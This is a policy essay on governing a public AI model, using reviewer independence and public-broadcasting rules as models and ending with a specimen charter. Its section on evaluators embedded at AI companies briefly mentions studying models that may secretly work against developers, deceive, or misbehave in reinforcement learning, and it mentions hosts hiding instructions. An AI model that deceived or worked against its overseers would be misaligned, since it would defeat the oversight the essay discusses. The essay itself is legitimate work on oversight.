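Meta worked with outside academics to study how its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected people during the 2020 US presidential election. It approached two lead academics, who recruited the others. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as fully independent and says that Meta didn't pay them. But Meta paid for the research itself, and its staff worked on it.

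Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project from the inside and reported on it publicly. He found the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he didn't consider the project a model for future research. He called the arrangement "independence by permission", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta held all the data and shared only certain kinds with the academics, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. The academics did have the final say over the papers' conclusions.

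Meta may also have influenced which findings came out first. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner recalls that Meta's researchers expected the experiments on people's feeds to show only small effects and pushed to finish those papers first. That order could have helped Meta argue against new regulation even if every paper was accurate.

A dispute over one of these experiments began in 2024. For three months around the election, some Facebook users saw the newest posts first while a comparison group kept the usual feed, ranked by an algorithm. The change made no significant difference to political polarisation. People who saw the newest posts first also saw more material from untrustworthy sources, which seemed to reflect well on the algorithm.

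Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed the algorithm during the experiment. After the election, the company took emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, which reduced the misinformation the comparison group saw. Readers might therefore have credited Facebook's ordinary algorithm with a reduction in misinformation that only the emergency version produced.

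The academics stood by their results, replying that they had measured the feed as it worked at the time and that their paper had warned that results might differ under other conditions. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the ordinary algorithm does. Meta had good reasons to limit false claims about the election, but it could change the system during the study, and the academics couldn't prevent that.

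When an auditor tests an AI model through its host's service, the host can update the model or its hidden instructions during the test. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by working on a fixed copy of the weights and requiring the host to keep a dated record of every change.

### Embedded assessors at AI companies

Outside researchers usually test a commercial model after the company has finished it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. These evaluators mainly look for dangerous behaviour in models, not dependence on a commercial partner, but their agreements are the most detailed recent examples of what AI companies will let a reviewer see and publish.

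Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the first such team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic gave six METR staff workspace and company equipment. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

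OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors on 16 November, each with a defined task: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models might secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

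OpenAI may ask the assessors to delay publication and can have confidential information removed from their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo announced. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

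Mowshowitz welcomes all this but considers it well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the promise. Apollo has since complained that OpenAI narrowed its pilot. As a result, Apollo may not be able to determine whether the models could act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

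This complaint is some evidence that one of the terms works, namely the reviewer's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal. Without it, readers might take an inconclusive report to mean that Apollo had looked everywhere and found nothing.

Redactions can be harmless if the reviewer is free to describe their effect. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies hadn't removed anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

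A reviewer who can read private documents can also show where a company's public account is incomplete. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of its report Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but outsiders learned how close the figure was to two only because METR had seen the private numbers.

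Critics doubt that reviewers who work at a company's invitation can ever be a real check on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that hosts some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these staff. The field has so few specialists that a strict ban on such ties might leave nobody competent to do the work, so disclosure seems a reasonable minimum. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, whom a bank can't ask to leave.

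The assessors also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this, and Korbak recalls being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

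Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the messages. A company may have to act if someone shares secrets carelessly, even with an approved evaluator. But employees who don't know what they may share will probably say less, and the three researchers fear that this has already begun. An agreement with a reviewer could reduce the problem by listing what staff may discuss and protecting anyone who keeps to the list.

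Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the system will resemble Gujarat's before the experiment. AI evaluators may resist the pressure better than the pollution auditors did, since some are nonprofits and all work in front of a much larger audience. But the risk of losing their licences didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

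### Auditors with a legal right of access

State audit offices don't need public broadcasters' consent to examine them. The head of the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) is an officer of the House of Commons and serves a single term of ten years. The prime minister and the chair of the Commons committee that examines public spending must agree on the appointment, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can end it early. Parliament also provides most of the office's money. The BBC pays the NAO a fee for the yearly audit of its accounts, but it can't switch to a more lenient auditor.

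The NAO's access to the BBC used to depend much more on negotiation. In 2009, when the NAO was studying the cost of radio programmes, the BBC would release details of presenters' pay only under a confidentiality agreement. The NAO refused to sign because the agreement would have limited what it could report to Parliament, and it had to finish the study without the figures. The current charter entitles the NAO to the documents it needs. The NAO can also examine whether the BBC and its commercial subsidiaries give value for money.

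The charter also bars the BBC's auditor, the NAO, from questioning the merits of editorial or creative decisions. The NAO could report that a drama ran over budget, but it couldn't object to the plot. A public AI project would need a similar limit, because it would be dangerous to let a state auditor demand changes to a model's answers about politics.

A right of access helps only if someone uses it well. Germany's state audit offices can examine the regional public broadcasters, but it was mainly journalists who exposed the spending scandal at RBB, the broadcaster for Berlin and Brandenburg, in 2022. RBB dismissed its director, Patricia Schlesinger, that August, and the two states' audit offices investigated in detail only afterwards.

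Audit offices also employ mostly accountants, who may not know how to compare two sets of weights, but they can hire specialists. Extending their audit rights to cover a commercial partner is harder. British law already gives the NAO access to some documents held by government contractors and grant recipients, which could include a cloud company's invoices and usage records. That access does not include running tests inside the company's data centre, so a public project would have to put such a right in its contract.

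### Five questions about a reviewer

These reviewers differ in who chooses them, who pays, who grants access, who publishes the results and who can end the review.

| Reviewer | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who publishes? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's auditors in the trial | A random draw | A central pool | The state, which can close plants that refuse an audit | The auditor reports to the regulator | The state |
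| DeepMind Health's panel | DeepMind | DeepMind | DeepMind | The panel | DeepMind or its owner |
| Meta's outside academics | Meta chose the first two | Meta paid for the research but not the academics | Meta | The academics | Meta |
| NAO at the BBC | Parliament and the prime minister | Mostly Parliament | The charter | The NAO | Ministers, by changing the charter |

The assessors embedded at AI companies resemble DeepMind's panel. They have fairly good rights to publish, but the company chose them, decides what they see and can decline to invite them back.

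Who pays the reviewer matters less if the company can't withhold payment or use it to choose the reviewer. Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. J-PAL reports that factories there again pay for their own audits, but at a fixed price, and software assigns the auditor without input from the factory or the regulator. The BBC likewise pays for Ofcom's supervision without choosing what Ofcom examines. Fixed fees remove the same temptation to please the client as the central payment pool tested in the original experiment, though that experiment doesn't prove that they work equally well.

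A reviewer with a generous budget can still miss a problem if the company chooses what evidence the reviewer sees. When the South Korean ministry's expert panel asked for training logs, the ministry had leverage because it could drop a team from the national programme. A public funder has similar leverage over a commercial partner before it signs a contract, but much less afterwards.

A reviewer's right to publish also needs a deadline. Michael Prescott's criticisms of the BBC reached a board committee months before the public heard about them, and then only through a leak. If a reviewer's report comes out automatically on a fixed date, with the company's reply attached, the company can still correct errors but can't withhold it.

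If the company can end the review, it can undo every other safeguard of the reviewer's independence, as happened at DeepMind Health. A public project's contract can set a fixed term for the review, let only the public side end it early, and bind any company that takes over the partner's business, though it can't make the partner accept a reviewer forever.

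## Which public broadcasting rules would work for an AI model?

An essay from the British policy institute Chatham House sets out one of the fullest plans for "a kind of BBC for AI". It proposes a British AI Corporation, with a charter and a mission to build AI that strengthens "fairness, honesty and creativity". The government would provide about £250 million to start it, enough to cover 300 experts at £200,000 a year each for about four years, not counting compute. The corporation would get preferential access to public supercomputers as long as it kept to its mission, and would later fund itself mainly from product income.

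The essay takes this last idea from the early BBC, which received a share of the price of every radio set and so had to make programmes that people wanted. But a corporation that earns money whenever people use its model has a reason to encourage use that does them no good. The same incentive would make it hard to switch off a popular function that turned out to be unfair, which the essay says the corporation should do. The condition on supercomputer access is more promising, as long as someone other than a minister decides whether the corporation has kept to its mission.

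In *The Possibilities of a ‘Public Service’ Intervention*, Jay makes a more general case for learning from broadcasting. Most technology policy tries to prevent harm, whereas governments created public broadcasters to provide something good. Jay quotes two economists who defended the BBC in 1997: "rules can only stop the undesirable, they cannot promote the desirable". Jay also accepts the objections that public broadcasting has been paternalistic, that a digital version could give governments more control over the internet, and that global technology companies are already entrenched. The benefits of a digital version are also harder to point to than children's programmes or regional news.

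The best evidence for sceptics is in a submission to Parliament by Demos, which supports the BBC. It cites a 2025 survey that classed 512 of the world's 606 public or state media outlets, or 84%, as "captured" or "controlled". This shows that the BBC is an unusual case to generalise from, but it doesn't predict what would happen in Switzerland, because many of the 512 are in countries without a free press.

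Tan and colleagues agree that inefficiency and capture are valid worries, but reply that public institutions have produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These examples show that public bodies can build difficult technology. They are less reassuring about capture, because an AI model, unlike a telescope, answers voters' questions about the government.

### Should a broadcaster run the model?

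Some people want the BBC itself to take on an AI role. *Revealed*, from the British think tank IPPR, recommends public funding for a BBC-led AI news service. David Reid, a professor at Liverpool Hope University, proposes a broader service called "Reith 2.0", after the BBC's first director-general. It would combine teaching material about AI with an existing open-weight model hosted under British control (Liverpool Hope University, *Liverpool Hope academic calls on incoming BBC Director General*, 2026). Reid cites the BBC's Computer Literacy Project of the 1980s as a precedent.

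Reid's plan avoids the cost of pretraining. The Lisbon researchers' chatbot also suggests that a local model can do well when it answers from reliable documents, which the BBC's large archive could provide.

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wants the BBC to have new public purposes on innovation and technology and on combating disinformation. When MPs asked the BBC about similar ideas in the government's green paper, the chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee summed up its answer as "Yes, it is a great idea, but we need the funding."

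Pressure to make savings is a serious obstacle to the BBC running an AI service. The National Audit Office has warned that further savings could weaken the BBC's data and cyber capability and delay the replacement of ageing technology (Priestley, 2026, *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings*). An AI service would also give ministers more leverage over the BBC at each charter review, because they would be negotiating over the country's main news source and its public chatbot at the same time. A separate institution with access to the BBC's archive would avoid this.

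### Four differences between programmes and models

A broadcaster can check most programmes before they go out, but a model writes a new answer each time, and nobody at the project reads most of them. Even a model that tests well beforehand can make many serious errors in use. Suppose a team asks a model 3,000 typical questions and finds no serious errors. If one answer in 1,000 contained such an error, the chance of a clean result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the team can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But at a million answers a day, a rate just below one in 1,000 would still mean almost 1,000 serious errors daily. Since no editor can approve every answer, rules for a model have to cover how developers train and test it and how they deal with patterns of errors.

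A broadcaster can drop a bad programme, but the Apertus team can't recall the copies of its model that people have downloaded, or the more than a hundred models that others have derived from them. Tan and colleagues point out that developers make many of the decisions that affect safety when they choose the data and pretrain the model, well before they release the weights. Later training may hide a trait without removing it. Checking whether a model fits its mandate is therefore most useful before pretraining, and a correction has to reach people who run older versions and derived models.

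The supply of advanced chips and cloud computing is much more concentrated than the supply of programmes. *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) puts the combined share of Microsoft, Google and Amazon at about two-thirds of the global market for the cloud computing used in AI. A rule that relies on fair market prices, or on the threat of switching suppliers, works less well when there are so few to choose from.

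Broadcasters now have a similar problem with distribution, and their charters haven't solved it. The Communications and Digital Committee reports that broadcast television's average weekly reach in the UK fell from 92% of people in 2015 to 54% last year. The BBC increasingly needs YouTube to reach everyone, but gives up audience data and control over how its programmes appear there. IPPR's *Levelling the playing field* describes a deal for the BBC to make programmes specifically for YouTube, some of which may never appear on the BBC's own services. The BBC also tries to stop AI companies from using its journalism, but ChatGPT still answers questions about BBC reports using other sources. A public model with a similar charter could be just as weak in dealing with the company that hosts it.

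Finally, a BBC charter lasts about a decade, while AI models become outdated within months. The current charter began more than five years before ChatGPT was released. Apertus reached version 1.5 ten months after its first release, and at that pace a ten-year charter would cover about 12 versions. An AI model's charter should therefore set out who makes decisions and how, and leave test scores and technical choices to a document that the project can revise more often.

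### A verdict on each rule

| Rule | Does it transfer? | Form for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | With changes | Purposes in order of priority, with minimum standards in an annex |
| Insulated appointments | Yes | Independent nominations that exclude politicians and people with ties to AI companies |
| Multi-year funding | With changes | Several years of money and guaranteed computing time |
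| Operational separation | With changes | Limits on what a partner's staff can see and decide |
| Public-value test | With changes | A short test before pretraining, sensitive new uses and closures |
| Outside regulator and complaints | With changes | A regulator that can test the model and investigate patterns of answers |
| Universal access | Not as free, unlimited use | Free weights and a free basic allowance |

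Chatham House's "fairness, honesty and creativity" would make a weak purpose clause, because a team could use it to justify almost any project. A better clause would rank the purposes, so that a team short of money knows whether to improve the model's ability in a minority language or its ability to write code. The annex could then set a minimum translation score for every new version. A government should also leave economic growth out of the purposes, as the Lords committee urged for the BBC, because a commercial partner could otherwise argue that whatever sells best serves the public.

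Rules on appointments are the easiest to apply to an AI model, since choosing a board doesn't depend on the technology. In Media Reform Coalition's *The Alternative Green Paper* (2026), a collection of proposals for the BBC, VLV suggests that an independent panel should appoint the BBC's non-executive directors. A panel for a public model would also have to exclude from the board anyone who works for an AI company or owns a large stake in one. The rule would have to cover companies that aren't partners, because they can also hire away a project's staff. Ai2, for example, lost staff to Microsoft, which wasn't funding OMAI. The rule would exclude many experts, but they could advise the board without voting.

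The funding rules need a bigger change. A broadcaster can predict most of its costs several years ahead, but the price of compute and the amount a useful model needs can both change quickly. A five-year grant should therefore promise GPU hours as well as money. Every year or two, an independent commission could publish a new estimate of the project's needs to reveal any shortfall before the grant ran out.

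The BBC's separation rules apply to its own commercial arm. They would work much the same way for a public AI project with a subsidiary, covering GPU hours instead of studio days. They don't cover an outside partner's engineers, who may need to work on the project's computers every day. Those engineers shouldn't see unpublished comparisons with their employer's products or help decide what the next model is for. Tan and colleagues also want to separate infrastructure providers from the organisations under evaluation. If a project tests a model on its partner's cloud, the partner may be able to see the test questions.

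A public-value test as slow as the BBC's could take longer than the gap between two versions of a model. An AI project should therefore limit the test to perhaps eight weeks and use it only for decisions that are hard to undo, such as pretraining or using the model to assess benefit claims. VLV would apply the BBC's test to closures as well as new services, which makes sense for a model too. A school that relies on the model in a minority language could lose more from its withdrawal than from a poor new feature.

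The part of the test that protects competitors should probably carry less weight in AI, where most competitors are much larger than the public project. IPPR draws a warning from Project Kangaroo, a shared streaming service that the BBC, ITV and Channel 4 proposed in 2007. The competition authority blocked it as a threat to competition. Kangaroo might have failed anyway, but blocking it did not stop foreign companies, Netflix and YouTube, from coming to dominate much of the market it would have entered.

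The Public AI Network suggests that a public regulator could oversee public AI in countries with healthy democracies. Its complaints procedure would have to differ from a broadcaster's, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. If someone complains about a false answer on tenants' rights, the regulator could ask the same version of the model that question 100 times, and also try different wordings. One false answer in 100 might not require a new version, but 30 would show a fault. The project would have to keep every version it had released. Tan and colleagues suggest that public funders could require this, along with access for auditors.

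Universal access is the hardest rule to transfer. An extra viewer costs a broadcaster almost nothing, but every answer from a model uses computing time. Suppose each answer costs a tenth of a penny and ten million people each ask ten questions a day. The bill would be £100,000 a day, or £36.5 million a year. A user who set the model to work on long programming tasks could cost far more than many ordinary users combined. A free daily allowance is more realistic than unlimited use. The free service should work with screen readers and in every national language, whichever company hosts it. Demos notes that the BBC has to provide subtitles, but some platforms that carry its programmes don't support them.

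### Who decides how a public model answers?

A broadcaster has editorial independence if its editors decide what to broadcast without orders from ministers or advertisers. A model has no editor when it answers a question, so the closest equivalent is control of its behaviour specification, a document that sets out how the model should answer, what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. The Apertus team wrote the Swiss AI Charter and used it in post-training.

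A behaviour specification resembles a broadcaster's editorial guidelines, and both cover matters such as accuracy and fairness. But people who apply editorial guidelines can ask for help, and a BBC producer must consult senior colleagues before filming someone secretly. A model has to apply its specification without help, and its training may not have taught it to do so reliably. The specification therefore shows what the developers intended, but someone has to test whether the model follows it. Testing a model is easier than testing a human editor, because an auditor can ask it thousands of questions and count how often its answers depart from the specification.

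Controlling the specification isn't enough by itself. If a ministry withholds its archives on a past war, the model may learn mostly the official account, even if the specification requires balance. A host can also add hidden instructions. The people responsible for the specification should approve the choice of training data and see any instructions that a host adds.

Sanders and colleagues want political oversight of decisions such as what data to use and whose interests to put first. That conflicts with editorial independence as broadcasters understand it. Sanders and colleagues also warn that a country can't uproot an essential technology every four to eight years, which might happen if each new government rewrote the specification.

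Politicians could set general rules without deciding particular answers. A parliament can reasonably decide whether a public model may learn from copyrighted books, or forbid it from helping people make weapons, but it shouldn't decide how the model describes the latest budget. Some cases are harder, such as a law that fixes the official name of a disputed territory. The model could give the official name and explain that others use a different one.

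Ministries also need some control over their own services. A tax office that builds a chatbot on the national model can tell it to discuss only taxes and to follow official guidance. People know they are talking to the tax office, so this doesn't compromise the national model as long as the instructions stay in that chatbot.

*The Alternative Green Paper*, by the campaign group CPBF North, proposes dividing the BBC director-general's job between a company boss and an editor-in-chief. This would suit a public AI project well, because if the same person negotiates for chips and controls the model's specification, the commercial partner can raise the specification while negotiating over chips. A separate editor-in-chief would still depend on the boss for staff and computing time, so the board should approve the editor's budget directly.

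The public could take part too. Dan Hind and Tom Mills propose a council of 120 people, chosen by lot, to hold the BBC's management to account. A similar panel could judge whether a model's answers on immigration or religion seem fair, though it would be less useful for choosing a training method. The chief editor should have to respond to the panel's recommendations but be free to reject some.

### A specimen charter

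Estmark is an invented country with two languages, Estmarkish and Sarnish. A public body, the Estmark Model Institute, is building its national model with a commercial cloud company.

1. **Purpose.** The Institute provides a language model for the people, public bodies and researchers of Estmark. If money or computing time runs short, it puts quality in the two national languages first. The board sets minimum standards in an annex and reviews them every year.
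2. **Board.** An independent panel nominates the nine members, and parliament confirms them by a two-thirds vote for a single six-year term. Nobody may serve who has held political office or worked for an AI company in the past three years, or who owns a significant stake in one.
3. **Behaviour.** A chief editor, whom the board appoints, writes the behaviour specification and approves the sources of training data. The Institute publishes changes to the specification 30 days before they take effect. Urgent safety changes can take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless the board confirms them.
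4. **Outside requests.** Ministers, officials and commercial partners may not give instructions about the model's answers. The Institute publishes any request from them within seven days. Parliament may change the general rules by law.
5. **Resources.** Parliament sets funding and computing time for five years after an independent commission publishes its advice. The Institute keeps enough money and computing capacity in reserve to run the current model for a year without any partner.
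6. **Partners.** No company may supply more than half of the Institute's computing. Each contract fixes prices until it ends, requires 12 months' notice from the partner and lets the Institute keep the weights, code and data. The Institute publishes everything in the contract except prices.
7. **Access.** Anyone may download the weights, and every resident has a free daily allowance. At least two hosts offer the model. They run it unchanged and publish any instructions they add.
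8. **Oversight.** Parliament appoints a commissioner by a two-thirds vote for one ten-year term. The commissioner investigates complaints, inspects training records, tests the model, publishes the results and can go to court to enforce this charter. The commissioner may not dictate political judgements.

### What happens when the partner triples its price?

The cloud company can't raise the price during the contract, so it gives 12 months' notice and offers a new contract at three times the old price. The Institute has been spending €20 million a year on compute, half of it with this company. It spends €8 million of the total on running the model and €12 million on training.

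If no other supplier offered a better deal, the €10 million that goes to the partner would buy only a third as much computing. In total, the Institute would have computing worth about €13.3 million at the old prices. Running the model would still take €8 million of that, leaving about €5.3 million for training. Users would notice nothing at first, but the next version would get less than half the computing time the Institute had planned.

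The charter therefore protects the service much better than it protects the next model. The Institute could use the notice period to look for another supplier, or share the cost of pretraining with other countries. Parliament could also set aside a larger reserve, though that would leave less money for training in normal years. If a chip shortage made every supplier triple its prices, the contract terms would give the Institute time to adjust but wouldn't lower the bill.

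### What happens when a minister asks for changed answers?

The interior minister telephones the Institute's chief executive to ask that the model stop telling people that official figures understate the number of assaults by police. Under clause 4, the Institute publishes the request, and the chief editor checks the answer against the evidence. The minister's complaint deserves the same attention as anyone else's. The editor keeps the answer if it is accurate. If the figures are in fact complete, the editor has the error corrected and explains why.

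The minister could then threaten the budget. Under the five-year settlement, the ministry couldn't cut funding quickly, but parliament could still cancel the settlement, as the US Congress did with funding for public broadcasting. Preventing that would require a court that can enforce the funding, as in Germany.

The minister might also approach the cloud company, which hosts the model and hopes to win a police contract. The company could add a hidden instruction to avoid the subject, in breach of clause 7. The commissioner could detect this by testing the hosted model against the published weights.

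Self-censorship would be much harder to detect. After one angry phone call, the chief editor might make the next version more cautious about the police, even if nobody had asked for that. The commissioner could compare the old and new versions' answers to a fixed set of questions about the government, and ask the editor to explain any large change. But an editor who had become nervous might still have a respectable explanation, such as wanting to avoid claims based on disputed figures.
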